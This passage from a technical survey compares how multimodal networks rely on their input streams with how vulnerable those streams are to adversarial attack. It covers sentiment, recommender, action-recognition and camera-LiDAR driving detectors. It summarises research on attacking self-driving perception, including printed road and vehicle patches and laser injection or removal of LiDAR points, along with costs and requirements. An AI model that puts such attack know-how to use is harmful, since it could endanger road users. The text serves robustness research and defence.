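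These figures compare an aimed attack with an evenly spread one. An attacker who can alter only one stream, and picks the wrong one, could lose much more than eight points. But shifting the budget requires gradients, and an attacker who has them can estimate every stream's vulnerability in one forward and one backward pass. Knowing which stream the network relies on most would help an attacker without gradients, but only if that stream is also the one estimated to be most vulnerable.

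### Text dominance in sentiment analysis

On CMU-MOSEI, the dominant stream is probably text, because people usually express opinions in words. Su, Tian and Song (2026) tested this in *Learning Shared Sentiment Prototypes for Adaptive Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* by replacing streams with zeros in a trained model. The model separated positive from negative clips with 86.57% accuracy with all three streams, 85.28% without audio, 84.48% without video and 62.85% without text. With text alone, it reached 85.09%.

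The model scored 62.83% with audio alone and 62.87% with video alone. In both cases its predictions had almost no correlation with the true sentiment, so it was probably giving much the same answer for most clips. Assuming it would also score about 62.85% with no input, the Shapley values are 22.7 percentage points for text, 0.7 for video and 0.3 for audio.

The zeros might have exaggerated the model's reliance on text, but two other experiments make this less likely. *Robust Incomplete Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Iterative Proxy Correction* (2026) describes a model trained with randomly missing streams that still did better on CMU-MOSEI with every combination that included text than with audio and video together. *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) reports training a multimodal language model separately on each combination of streams from the smaller dataset CMU-MOSI. Text alone gave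 the best estimates of sentiment strength, although text with video was slightly better at separating positive from negative.

Models with different architectures also rely most on text. *TF-Mamba* (2025) reports that losing text caused the largest performance drop on CMU-MOSEI, whether text was missing alone or with another modality. *Knowledge-Guided Dynamic Modality Attention Fusion Framework for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2024) cites three earlier studies in which accuracy on CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI fell from over 80% to somewhere above 50% without text.

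None of these models is HighMMT, and the network's design could matter. Su and colleagues' model processes text with BERT, a pretrained language model, while its audio and video features come from conventional extraction tools. This gives text an advantage it may not have in HighMMT, where all streams share one encoder. The closest match to HighMMT is MulT, a transformer that also combines streams through cross-attention. According to *MMP* (2024), MulT lost little accuracy on CMU-MOSI without audio, video or both, but a great deal without text.

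HighMMT's accuracy also suggests that it relies mainly on text on CMU-MOSEI, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not test this. If 62.85% is a typical accuracy for audio and video without text on this dataset, most of the difference between that and HighMMT's 77.92% must come from text. The comparison is rough because the two papers may treat neutral clips differently.

Cross-attention may help explain why perturbing a minor stream can do so much harm. Three streams form three pairs, and video belongs to two of them, including the pair with text, so perturbed video features can distort what the network extracts from clean text. Under the extended bound for earlier fusion, video would have a high indicator because perturbing it changes another stream's margin as well as its own.

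Attacking the features directly may also overstate what an attacker could do with an actual video. At strength 0.5, the attacker can change the features by half their length, and there may be no real video that produces the resulting features. Similarly, a small shift in a sentence's features may not correspond to any other sentence. The modalities might therefore rank differently for an attacker who has to edit the video file or the transcript.

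An attacker also can't safely assume that text dominates in every sentiment task. On CH-SIMS, a Chinese dataset, Su and colleagues' model lost 11.0 points without text and 6.6 without video, a much smaller gap than on the English data.

### Product recommenders with similar reliance on images and text

Vulnerability can also differ between two streams that contribute about equally. Shang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Recommendation via Modality Balancing*, attacked five recommenders that use product images and descriptions from Amazon. These systems score each product on each stream, then combine the scores to rank products for a user. The margin here is the score of a product the user chose minus the score of one the user did not choose.

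The attack took one gradient step on the image features and text features, changing each set by at most 5% of its length. On the recommender GRCN, with a dataset of baby products, it reduced the average image margin from 0.772 to 0.190 and the text margin from 0.656 to 0.375. The text margin was too small to make up for the drop in the image margin, and the combined margin fell from 0.912 to 0.530. For one user, the chosen product's image score fell from 2.299 to 0.145, while its text score fell only from 2.227 to 1.590.

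The images lost 2.1 times as much margin as the text. Their larger contribution before the attack explains a factor of only 1.2. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from greater sensitivity per unit of margin under these budgets. An attacker who knew how much each stream contributed would have correctly chosen the images, but would have greatly underestimated the difference.

Shang and colleagues call this unequal fall "modality imbalance", which other researchers use for unequal learning. They conclude that images are the more sensitive stream for baby products and text for clothing. They base this partly on versions of each recommender that they trained on a single stream and then attacked. Recall@20 is the share of a user's chosen products that appear among the top 20 recommendations. The table gives the percentage of its original value that each version lost, calculated from their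 results:

| Recommender | Baby products, images only | Baby products, text only | Clothing, images only | Clothing, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMGCN | 94% | 28% | 44% | 53% |
| VBPR | 59% | 74% | 34% | 49% |
| GRCN | 33% | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| SLMRec | 46% | 24% | 66% | 68% |
| MMGCL | 12% | 13% | 29% | 32% |

Which modality is more fragile depends on the recommender as well as the products. For baby products, images were much more fragile in MMGCN and SLMRec, text was more fragile in VBPR, and the two modalities were almost equally fragile in the other two recommenders. For clothing, text was more fragile in four of the five, but the gap was large only in VBPR and, to a lesser extent, MMGCN.

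GRCN is the most surprising case. Its image margin collapsed in the combined network, yet its image-only and text-only versions each lost about a third of their recall. These results are compatible because margins and recall measure different things. But an attacker who tested only the single-modality versions would have found no reason to attack images rather than text.

Reliance does not explain the pattern for baby products either. Without an attack, all five recommenders had slightly better recall with text alone than with images alone. Images were clearly more fragile in MMGCN and SLMRec, even though they were the slightly weaker source of recommendations.

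### Action recognition from video and body joints

In one study of human action recognition, the dominant stream also appears to be the easiest to attack. In *Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that combine colour video with skeleton data, which track the positions of body joints over time. One of their datasets, iMiGUE, contains 18,419 clips of small gestures in 32 categories.

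On iMiGUE, the undefended network had an accuracy of 62.37%. Ten steps of PGD against the colour video alone reduced this to 0.35%, while the same attack on the skeleton alone reduced it to 19.94%. Colour video is also the more informative stream on this dataset. Liu and colleagues trained a network on video alone that reached 59.48% accuracy, compared with 46.86% for one trained on the skeleton alone.

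Single-stream accuracy is only indirect evidence of reliance, and on CREMA-D it pointed to the wrong stream. The 12.6-point gap on iMiGUE makes video more likely to be the dominant stream, but testing the combined network with a stream missing would show this directly.

The colour video was also the easier target on NTU-RGB+D, a larger dataset of 60 everyday actions. Accuracy fell from 88.09% to 6.39% when PGD altered the video and to 25.18% when it altered the skeleton data.

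Attacking one stream caused large losses in accuracy even when the other stayed clean. With only the video perturbed, the iMiGUE network was almost always wrong. It could not fall back on the clean skeleton, although 46.86% accuracy is possible from the skeleton alone. Attacking only the skeleton, which is less informative, still removed more than two thirds of the network's accuracy, so the skeleton is also a useful target for an attacker who cannot alter the video.

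The choice of budget may explain much of the difference between the streams. Liu and colleagues allowed every value in both streams to change by up to 8/255, but the 224 × 224 picture in the earlier comparison has 150,528 values, while a skeleton of 25 joints in three dimensions has 75. For the simple unit that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analysed, an equal change per value would make the picture about 45 times as vulnerable, regardless of which stream the network relied on. Trained networks may not follow this ratio.

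### Audio-visual and vision-language networks

Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured reliance in an audio-visual network on Kinetics-Sounds by masking up to 30% of each clip's duration. Masking the video lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points more than masking the same proportion of the sound, so the network relied more on video. Yang and colleagues found that their network relied more on audio on the same dataset. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used VGG to encode video and AlexNet to encode audio, which may have favoured video. An outsider who knew only the dataset could not have predicted which modality each network relied on more.

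Masking audio and video at the same moments did more damage than masking them at different moments, because an intact stream could fill in for a gap in the other. This test removes only short pieces of information, so it is milder than removing a whole stream. With less than 20% of the clip masked, the network was still right at least half the time.

Their adversarial attacks perturbed audio and video together, so they do not show which is more vulnerable. The experiments tested how well perturbations transfer between networks. Perturbations computed on one audio-visual network with a single gradient step fooled seven others 31.7% of the time on average. Randomly masking parts of the clip while computing the perturbation raised this rate by up to 3.8 points for audio masking, 9.3 for video masking and 13.8 for both. The larger gain from video masking suggests that the original perturbations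 depended too closely on details of the video, but it does not show that attacking video alone would work better.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues altered both sound and picture, and added two aims to the usual attack: to make the features of the two streams less similar to each other, and to keep the effects of the perturbation consistent over time. When they computed perturbations on seven of their eight networks together, the attack succeeded every time against the eighth. The networks had similar designs and the same training data, which favours the attacker. Still, the result shows that an attacker can succeed without access to the target's weights and without first identifying its dominant stream.

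The dominant stream and the easiest target are more likely to differ in vision-language networks, because pixels are much easier than words to change by small amounts. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See-Saw Modality Balance*, muted one stream at a time in networks that classify pairs of images and text. Images mattered more for recognising food on UPMC Food-101, and text mattered more for recognising hate on Hateful Memes. On MM-IMDb, a film dataset, muting either stream reduced performance by a similar amount. On the first two datasets, the loss of a separate classifier on the dominant stream also fell faster during training, as the greedy learner hypothesis predicts.

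Jain and colleagues' survey lists 65 experimental works on attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal language models, 58 of which use image or video input. They explain that the image encoders in these models were often trained earlier on images alone and inherit known weaknesses from that training. Perturbations designed for ordinary image classifiers can therefore mislead the encoder, which passes distorted features to the language model. The count reflects where researchers have aimed their attacks and is not evidence that an image attack does more damage than a text attack of comparable size.

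Models that answer questions about images may rely heavily on text and still be vulnerable to attacks on the image. In shuffling tests by Gat and colleagues, LXMERT relied more on the question, but the image still influenced its answers enough for an image attack to matter. An image attack might have little effect on the yes/no questions that CSS answered almost as well with shuffled images.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues asked VideoLLaMA2, a language model that accepts video and sound, to name the main object making the sound in a clip. Perturbations they computed on conventional audio-visual networks deceived it in 74 of 100 cases, compared with 41 for the best earlier method. In one case, the model identified an aeroplane as car racing. Because the researchers perturbed both the video and the sound, it is unclear which was responsible for the errors.

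Researchers could run a cleaner test on Kwon and colleagues' three datasets by attacking only the images, with the same pixel budget, and comparing the damage. If reliance predicts vulnerability well, the attack should do the most harm on Food-101 and the least on Hateful Memes. Similar damage on all three would suggest that the image encoder's sensitivity matters more than reliance. Adding attacks that replace a few words would help show whether the image is also the easier target when the model relies mostly on text.

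The table lists the cases according to what the researchers measured and what other experiments suggest.

| Study | Network and data | Dominant stream | Easiest stream to attack | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Action recognition, iMiGUE | Probably colour video, from single-stream accuracy | Colour video | Probably coincide |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | HighMMT, CMU-MOSEI | Probably text, from tests of other models | Video, in feature space | Probably differ |
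| Shang and colleagues | Five recommenders, baby products | None clear; text slightly better alone | Varies between recommenders | No consistent relation |
| Zhang, Liang and colleagues | Audio-visual network, Kinetics-Sounds | Video, from masking | Not measured separately | Not both measured |
| Kwon and colleagues | Vision-language classifiers | Images, text or neither, depending on the dataset | Not measured | Not both measured |

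## Attacks on camera-LiDAR detectors that rely mainly on LiDAR

Self-driving cars use 3D object detectors to find the vehicles, pedestrians and other objects around them. For each object, the detector outputs a category, a box that marks its position and size, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many detectors combine cameras with LiDAR, which produces a cloud of 3D points. A camera records colour and texture, but the network has to infer distance from the image.

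Camera-LiDAR detectors are a useful test case because they usually rely heavily on LiDAR, while the camera is often easier for an attacker to reach. Researchers mostly measure the detectors' accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of the average precision for each object category and runs from 0 to 1. Average precision is high when a detector finds most objects in a category and few of its boxes are wrong.

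### How much the detectors rely on LiDAR

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, introduced the RoboBEV benchmark and used it to test detectors with one sensor missing. Many of these detectors convert the features from both sensors into a top-down map, or bird's-eye view, before combining them. To simulate the loss of the cameras, the researchers set every pixel to zero. To simulate the loss of LiDAR, they kept only the points in a 90-degree sector ahead of the car, because no detector worked without any points.

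Even with that sector left, BEVFusion lost 89% of its mAP and TransFusion lost 95%. Losing the cameras cost them only 9% and 11%.

Recent work on sensor failure finds that newer detectors also rely mainly on LiDAR. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports that none of seven standard fusion detectors scored above 0.001 mAP when LiDAR was removed completely, although all seven scored between 0.56 and 0.63 without cameras. The paper's design, Grace-BEV, adds image processing that does not depend on LiDAR, and half of its later training examples have one sensor missing. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) instead passes features from either sensor, or from both together, through one shared network trained on a mixture of all three cases.

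| Detector | Tested by | Both sensors | Without LiDAR | Without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Xie and colleagues | 0.685 | 0.079 (forward sector kept) | 0.625 |
| TransFusion | Xie and colleagues | 0.645 | 0.034 (forward sector kept) | 0.576 |
| BEVFusion | Essl and colleagues | 0.669 | 0.011 | 0.564 |
| SB-BEVFusion | Essl and colleagues | 0.674 | 0.200 | 0.645 |
| UniBEV | Essl and colleagues | 0.642 | 0.350 | 0.582 |
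| BEVFusion-MIT | Zhang, Wang and Zuo | 0.669 | 0.000 | 0.562 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | Zhang, Wang and Zuo | 0.683 | 0.328 | 0.636 |

The gap arises only partly because cameras are less informative for this task. Xie and colleagues report that BEVFusion scored 0.356 when trained on cameras alone and 0.647 when trained on LiDAR alone. The fused network scored only 0.079, even though its cameras were intact and some of its LiDAR points remained.

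The missing-stream test probably also exaggerates the reliance. Zhang, Wang and Zuo trained one version of Grace-BEV with missing cameras but never with missing LiDAR, and it scored 0.052 without LiDAR. The version trained with each sensor missing from a quarter of the examples scored 0.328, about the same as a camera-only detector (0.326). But even the detectors built to survive sensor failure lose much more accuracy without LiDAR than without cameras, so LiDAR is still their dominant stream.

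Some fusion designs rely on the two sensors more evenly. *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) simulated fog, rain, snow and strong sunlight in one sensor while leaving the other clean, and compared four ways of combining the sensors. One turns the image into extra 3D points and adds them to the LiDAR point cloud. The other three combine features in voxels (small cubes of space), along the camera's lines of sight, or in a bird's-eye view. The table gives average precision for cars, in percent, averaged over the four kinds of weather at two strengths.

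| Fusion design | Clean | Weather in LiDAR only | Weather in camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual points (VirConv) | 87.9 | 81.1 | 84.1 |
| Voxels (FocalsConv) | 85.5 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| Rays (VFF) | 85.3 | 66.6 | 81.1 |
| Bird's-eye view (3D-CVF) | 78.9 | 61.7 | 77.2 |

The ray and bird's-eye-view designs lost four to ten times as much precision from bad LiDAR data as from bad camera images, while the voxel design lost about the same from each. The pattern held when Huang, Yu and colleagues rebuilt the detectors with the same backbone, so the fusion design itself seems to matter.

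The balance between camera and LiDAR also depends on the weather, because the same fog may not destroy equal amounts of information in the two sensors. Light fog lowered the voxel detector's score by 24 points when it affected the camera and by 11 when it affected LiDAR, but heavy snow did more harm when it affected LiDAR. An outsider who guesses that a camera-LiDAR detector relies mainly on LiDAR will usually be right, but the guess is safer if they also know the type of fusion.

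### Attacks through the camera

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked the camera stream, the less important of the two. They reasoned that almost anyone can print a patterned patch and place it in a camera's view, whereas tampering with LiDAR takes special equipment. They tested six fusion detectors and, for comparison, the camera-only detector BEVFormer.

They first confirmed that the fusion detectors relied mainly on LiDAR. Scrambling some of the LiDAR points did far more damage than scrambling some of the pixels. In published results for five of the six designs, versions trained on LiDAR alone also performed nearly as well as the fused versions. For DeepInteraction, adding cameras raised mAP only from 0.692 to 0.699.

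One form of the attack placed a patch on the road in front of a stationary car to hide any objects nearby. The other placed a patch on the back of a vehicle to hide only that vehicle. Neither altered the LiDAR data. The table shows the results next to the gain in mAP that each design gets from adding cameras to LiDAR.

| Detector | Gain from cameras | mAP, clean | mAP, patch on road | Target's score, clean | Target's score, patch on vehicle |
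|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.030 | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.088 | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.034 | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.007 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.045 | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | not reported | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | – | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

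The patch on the vehicle worked against every detector. Across the six fusion models, the target's average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 that Cheng and colleagues required for a valid detection, even though the LiDAR data still included points from the vehicle. TransFusion's score for the target fell by 89%, almost as much as the 90% drop for BEVFormer, which does not use LiDAR.

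A detector's gain from its cameras did not predict how much the patch lowered its target score. BEVFusion-MIT gained the most and its target score fell the least, by 69%, while DeepInteraction gained almost nothing and its score fell by 83%. With only five designs to compare, this could be chance. The gain also comes from comparing separately trained networks, so it only roughly indicates how much the fused network uses its cameras.

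The patch on the road strongly affected only two detectors. BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. The patch barely affected the other four fusion detectors.

The road patch lowered BEVFusion-MIT's mAP by 38%. When Zhang, Wang and Zuo blanked all six cameras of the same design, mAP fell by only 16%. The two tests used different scenes, so the gap may not be exactly this large, but misleading images seem able to do more harm than blank ones. A detector that could recognise the attack and ignore its cameras would do better than one that kept using them.

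Cheng and colleagues tested each form of the attack on a single driving scene, using the first half of the frames to create the patch and the second half to measure its effect. The road patch was therefore made for the place where they tested it, though the objects around the car changed. Its effect on BEVFusion-PKU also nearly disappeared when the patch was ten metres away.

The patch also worked when printed. The researchers photographed three people near a printed patch on a closed road, then replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames of a driving dataset with these photographs. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The researchers did not test a complete self-driving car, which might also track objects from one frame to the next and brake for other reasons.

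A patch covers only part of the camera image, but within that part it can change the pixels as much as the printer allows. These experiments therefore show how far an attacker can move the detector's output by altering a limited area of the image. They provide less evidence about how sensitive the output is to tiny changes.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, had already shown that much less visible changes could work. They attacked AVOD, an earlier camera-LiDAR detector, by altering pixels directly, and hid 94% of the vehicles and 97% of the pedestrians and cyclists that it had previously found. One patch made to work on many different vehicles hid 64% of them, while patches of random noise hid none.

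They also tested which sensor AVOD followed when the two disagreed. They paired the image from each of 600 road scenes with the LiDAR data from the others, which gave 360,000 combinations. In this form of shuffling test, AVOD still found 91% of the objects in the LiDAR data even though the image showed a different scene, which suggests that it relies strongly on LiDAR.

Park and colleagues call the image stream the detector's "Achilles' heel". In their experiments, the detector still found most of the LiDAR objects when given a completely wrong picture, but missed nearly all of them when given a slightly altered version of the right one. The wrong pictures were random, whereas the alterations came from a search for harmful changes.

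Making AVOD detect a vehicle that was not there took a median distortion per pixel of more than 1.3, compared with about 0.28 for hiding an object. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to AVOD's reliance on LiDAR. Relying on LiDAR may therefore make some attacks through the camera harder without preventing others.

### How the network's design affects the damage

Cheng and colleagues use a small network to explain how an attack on the camera input, which the detector relies on less, can affect the output. Each image feature affects the fused features through a weight, so a low weight limits the damage only if the attacker cannot change the image feature much. If the network leaves the altered feature out of the fusion, the attack has no effect.

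This explains how a patch on a car can affect that car's score, but not why a patch on the road hid nearby pedestrians from only some detectors. Cheng and colleagues traced that difference mainly to the image backbone.

Both BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer, whose attention layers let distant parts of an image influence one another. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use ResNet, a convolutional network that processes the image in small local areas. A pattern on the road can therefore change the features computed for a pedestrian several metres away much more easily in the BEVFusion models than in the other four.

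The fusion step could also have been responsible, because both BEVFusion models combine the sensors in a bird's-eye view and start their search for objects from the fused features. To separate the two explanations, Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet backbone and kept the fusion design. In their maps of where an attack on the image could do damage, the vulnerable areas became more concentrated on the objects. This supports the backbone explanation, although they did not report another full road-patch attack on the retrained network.

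Other publicly available driving systems, such as Baidu Apollo and Autoware, detect objects separately with each sensor and then combine the detections. A patch would corrupt only the camera's detections, and the result would depend on how much weight the system gave them. Cheng and colleagues think earlier LiDAR attacks succeeded against Apollo because it gives more weight to LiDAR. In such a system, the sensor with more weight could be the better target. Cheng and colleagues attacked only detectors that combine the sensor data earlier.

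### Attacks through LiDAR

An attacker can also add false points to the LiDAR data by sending timed laser pulses to the sensor. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who can do this but cannot interfere with the camera and knows nothing about the network. They tested three LiDAR-only detectors and five systems that combine LiDAR with cameras, including AVOD and Apollo.

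Simply adding the points of a fake car in front of the vehicle often fooled LiDAR-only detectors. The same attack mostly failed against fusion detectors, with success rates below 1% for some, because nothing in the camera image matched the fake car. The camera can therefore block an attack on LiDAR even in a detector that relies mainly on LiDAR and would perform well without the camera.

Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that avoided the conflict. A camera shows the direction of a car but does not directly measure its distance, so false points placed in line with a real car, but nearer or farther away, can agree with the picture. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is. All eight systems were significantly vulnerable to this attack, and existing defences against false LiDAR points did not stop it.

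The attack could create a false object, hide a real one or make a car appear at the wrong distance. It is particularly well suited to targeting a LiDAR-dominant detector, because distance is what LiDAR measures best and what the camera is least able to check.

LiDAR attackers are now more capable than Hallyburton and colleagues assumed when they allowed for up to 200 false points. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites a laser device that can inject 4,200 false points and a method based on electromagnetic interference that injected 16,000. Other equipment can suppress real points, and when it worked in published tests, it removed 90% to 100% of the points in the targeted sector.

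Removing points is much closer to the missing-stream test than adding a patch is, because it deletes part of the dominant stream. Reliance on that stream should therefore predict the damage well. In one of the sensor-failure tests by Zhang, Wang and Zuo, objects lost their LiDAR returns at a rate of 0.5, and the mAP of BEVFusion-MIT fell from 0.669 to 0.343. The cameras still showed those objects, but the detector could make little use of the images.

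A detector that withstands one LiDAR attack better than other detectors may withstand another worse, so a single figure for its vulnerability through LiDAR would hide the difference. ATLAS simulates false and missing points in recorded drives and tests nine detectors, one of which also uses cameras. Detectors that were more accurate on clean data tended to cope better with missing points, but false points fooled them more often. Zhang, Panse and colleagues attribute this weakness against false points to a common training technique that pastes recorded objects into other scenes.

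### Attacks on each sensor of the same detector

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, attacked the camera and the LiDAR one at a time. They built most of their detectors from the same base network, YOLOv4, to compare fusion with a single sensor. They represented the LiDAR data as a depth map with the same layout as the camera image. These detectors draw 2D boxes on the image, a task in which distance matters less.

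Without an attack, the early-fusion detector reached 0.361 mAP and the late-fusion detector 0.350. The image-only detector reached 0.322 and the LiDAR-only detector 0.238, so the camera was more informative than LiDAR here. Whether LiDAR dominates depends on both the task and the sensors.

The fusion detectors were usually more robust to an attack on one sensor than a detector that used only that sensor. This is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, because a second sensor can make an attack harder and still leave the detector easy to fool. Before adversarial training, early fusion withstood attacks on the whole image better than late fusion, contrary to the intuition that late fusion limits the damage.

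LiDAR attacks hardly affected the early-fusion detector on the KITTI driving dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the detector made little use of LiDAR. If so, relying little on LiDAR protected it from these attacks.

In AVOD, by contrast, attacks through either sensor did serious damage, and LiDAR was the more vulnerable. Park and colleagues found that AVOD follows LiDAR when the sensors disagree, so the sensor it relies on most also appears to be the more vulnerable one. However, Wang, Wu and colleagues measured image changes in pixel intensity and LiDAR changes in metres, and they stress that the two are not directly comparable.

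Comparing the same LiDAR attack across detectors avoids this problem, because the attack has the same units in each. AVOD was much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks than the YOLO detectors. Its greater reliance on LiDAR could be the reason, but Wang, Wu and colleagues offer another explanation. AVOD converts the points into a bird's-eye view that preserves each point's movement, while creating a depth map partly smooths it out. The representation of the LiDAR data could therefore change a detector's vulnerability even if the detector relied on LiDAR equally.

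### Adversarial training on one sensor

Adversarial training may partly protect the easier target. When Park and colleagues applied it to AVOD's images, the success rate of their disappearance attack fell from 94% to 63%. They did not test whether the training changed AVOD's resistance to LiDAR attacks.

Wang, Wu and colleagues did test for such side effects. After adversarial training on whole images, their fusion detectors were much less robust to LiDAR attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks also tended to weaken the detectors against image attacks, but less so. One late-fusion detector, trained on LiDAR attacks limited to the areas around cars, lost almost no robustness to image attacks. Training AVOD on attacks against either sensor also slightly improved its resistance to attacks on that sensor and reduced its resistance to attacks on the other.

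Part of the harm is a general loss of accuracy. Training the early-fusion detector on whole-image attacks lowered its mAP on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200. A detector that starts at 0.200 will usually also score low under a LiDAR attack, even if the attack does no more damage than before.

The network may also have come to rely more on LiDAR. If the images are unreliable during training, the network can reduce its loss by giving more weight to LiDAR, and a change in the LiDAR data would then affect the output more. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not measure reliance before and after training, so this remains a guess. A missing-stream test on both versions of the detector would help check it.

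Training on attacks against one sensor did not even reliably protect against attacks on that sensor. The early-fusion detector became less robust to image attacks after training on them, except when the attacks were so strong that every detector did badly. Training on attacks against both sensors together gave slightly better results. For AVOD, joint training gave about the same resistance to LiDAR attacks as training on LiDAR attacks alone, and much higher resistance to image attacks.

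A developer who trains a detector to resist only camera attacks, because attackers can reach the camera most easily, could therefore make LiDAR a better target. An attacker who knew about this training might benefit from attacking LiDAR instead.

### The most vulnerable sensor and the cheapest to reach

Cheng and colleagues argue that a fusion detector is only as strong as its most vulnerable sensor. This is plausible, but they attacked only the camera, so their experiments do not show which sensor is most vulnerable. An attack through LiDAR might have done as much damage or more. Park and colleagues say that LiDAR-only attacks on AVOD are easier, but they report no experiment that tests this.

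The camera's main advantage to an attacker is the low cost of the equipment. The other costs are less one-sided:

| Attack | Sensor | Equipment | Knowledge of the network | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, Cheng and colleagues | Camera | Printed patch | Complete | Recordings of the target or scene |
| Altered pixels, Park and colleagues | Camera | Access to the digital image | Complete | None reported |
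| False points, Hallyburton and colleagues | LiDAR | Laser device | None | Approximate position of a nearby car |
| False or missing points, Zhang, Panse and colleagues | LiDAR | Laser device | None | A position near the vehicle and the sensor's scan pattern |

A patch costs little to print and stays in place after the attacker leaves, but Cheng and colleagues' attacker has to know the network's architecture and weights. A company can keep these secret, and obtaining them could cost more than a laser. The LiDAR attacker needs better equipment and has to aim it at a moving vehicle, but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

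The researchers also make opposite assumptions about the attacker's access, though both can be right for different attackers. Hallyburton and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot affect the camera, while Park and colleagues consider physical attacks on the camera more realistic.

If a laser device hides a car in 90% of attempts and a patch hides it in 60%, LiDAR is the more vulnerable sensor under these two attacks. Many attackers would still choose to attack the camera if the patch cost a hundredth as much. Their choice would reflect their resources, not which stream the network relies on.

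None of these studies compares the two sensors as targets for an attacker with a fixed amount of money, time and knowledge. The closest comparison is on AVOD, which different groups attacked through each sensor. But Park and colleagues altered pixels with full knowledge of the network, Hallyburton and colleagues added LiDAR points with no knowledge of it, and Wang, Wu and colleagues used budgets in different units. Their success rates therefore cannot show which sensor such an attacker should choose.

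A fairer experiment would give the attacker the same goal, such as hiding one particular car, and the same information about the detector for both camera and LiDAR attacks. It would cap the total cost and report the best result through each sensor alone. Repeating it on detectors with different levels of reliance, such as the voxel and bird's-eye-view designs that Huang, Yu and colleagues tested, would show whether the better sensor to attack depends on which one the detector relies on most. The better target could also change over time, since cheaper and more capable laser equipment would make LiDAR more attractive to attackers even if the detectors stayed the same.

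## How balancing methods change training

Some designers of camera-LiDAR detectors remove one sensor's data from some training examples, so that the network has to learn from the other sensor. Most balancing methods keep the examples complete and instead change the loss, the learning rate or the size of an encoder's updates.

Researchers judge these methods mainly by accuracy on ordinary inputs. A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the network relies on its streams more evenly, because a change to training can raise accuracy in other ways.

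### Slowing the leading encoder

The gradient modulation of Peng and colleagues, known as OGM-GE, repeats four steps on every batch of training clips:

1. Score each stream alone. For audio, take the audio terms of the class scores plus half of the constants, convert them to probabilities, and record the probability of the correct class. Do the same for video.
2. Add up each stream's scores over the batch and divide one total by the other. Call the ratio ρ for the stream that is ahead, so that ρ is greater than 1.
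3. Multiply the gradient of the leading encoder by k = 1 − tanh(αρ). The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so a bigger lead means a smaller update. The other encoder keeps its full gradient.
4. Add random noise to the gradients and update the weights.

The developer chooses the strength α, between 0 and 1, by testing on validation data.

Suppose a batch has two clips. The first is the breaking window from the camera example. Its audio terms alone give breaking glass a probability of 0.93, and its video terms alone give 0.32. The second clip scores 0.55 for audio and 0.42 for video. The audio total is 1.48 and the video total is 0.74, so their ratio ρ is 2.0. With α = 0.3, k is 1 − tanh(0.6) = 0.46.

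If one weight in the audio encoder has a gradient of 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight now moves by 0.00009 instead of 0.0002. A video weight with a gradient of 0.01 still moves by 0.00001. Before the noise is added, the audio step is about nine times as large as the video step, instead of twenty times.

This update helps the video encoder later in training, because the fused error that both encoders share stays high for longer. The update does not itself make the video encoder's step larger. In the simple model where audio learns six times as fast as video, the fused margin reached 3.5 after about 5 units of time, and video supplied 0.5 of it. If the audio margin grew at 0.46 times its usual rate throughout, the fused margin would take about 9 units to reach 3.5, but video would supply 0.93 of it.

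Gradients vary randomly from batch to batch, and Peng and colleagues cite evidence that this variation helps a network generalise. Scaling down a gradient also reduces its variation, so they add noise with the same covariance as the batch gradient, which more than restores what the scaling removed. In the example, the audio encoder's gradient variance ends up at 1.21 times its original value. The algorithm as written also adds noise to the video encoder's gradient, which was not scaled down, and so doubles its variance.

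OGM-GE scales only the encoders' gradients. The classifier's weights, including the block that multiplies the audio features, train on the full gradient, so the network can keep increasing the fusion weight of the stream whose encoder OGM-GE is slowing. The algorithm also has no term for sensitivity, since its scores measure only how strongly each stream supports the correct class on clean clips. Fusion weights and sensitivities may both change as the encoders learn different features, but OGM-GE does not control the direction of those changes.

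On CREMA-D, the dataset of acted emotions, OGM-GE raised accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Peng and colleagues also tested the scaling and the noise separately:

| Training | CREMA-D | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| Scaling only | 59.0% | not reported |
| Noise only | 60.2% | 50.3% |
| Scaling and noise | 61.9% | 50.6% |

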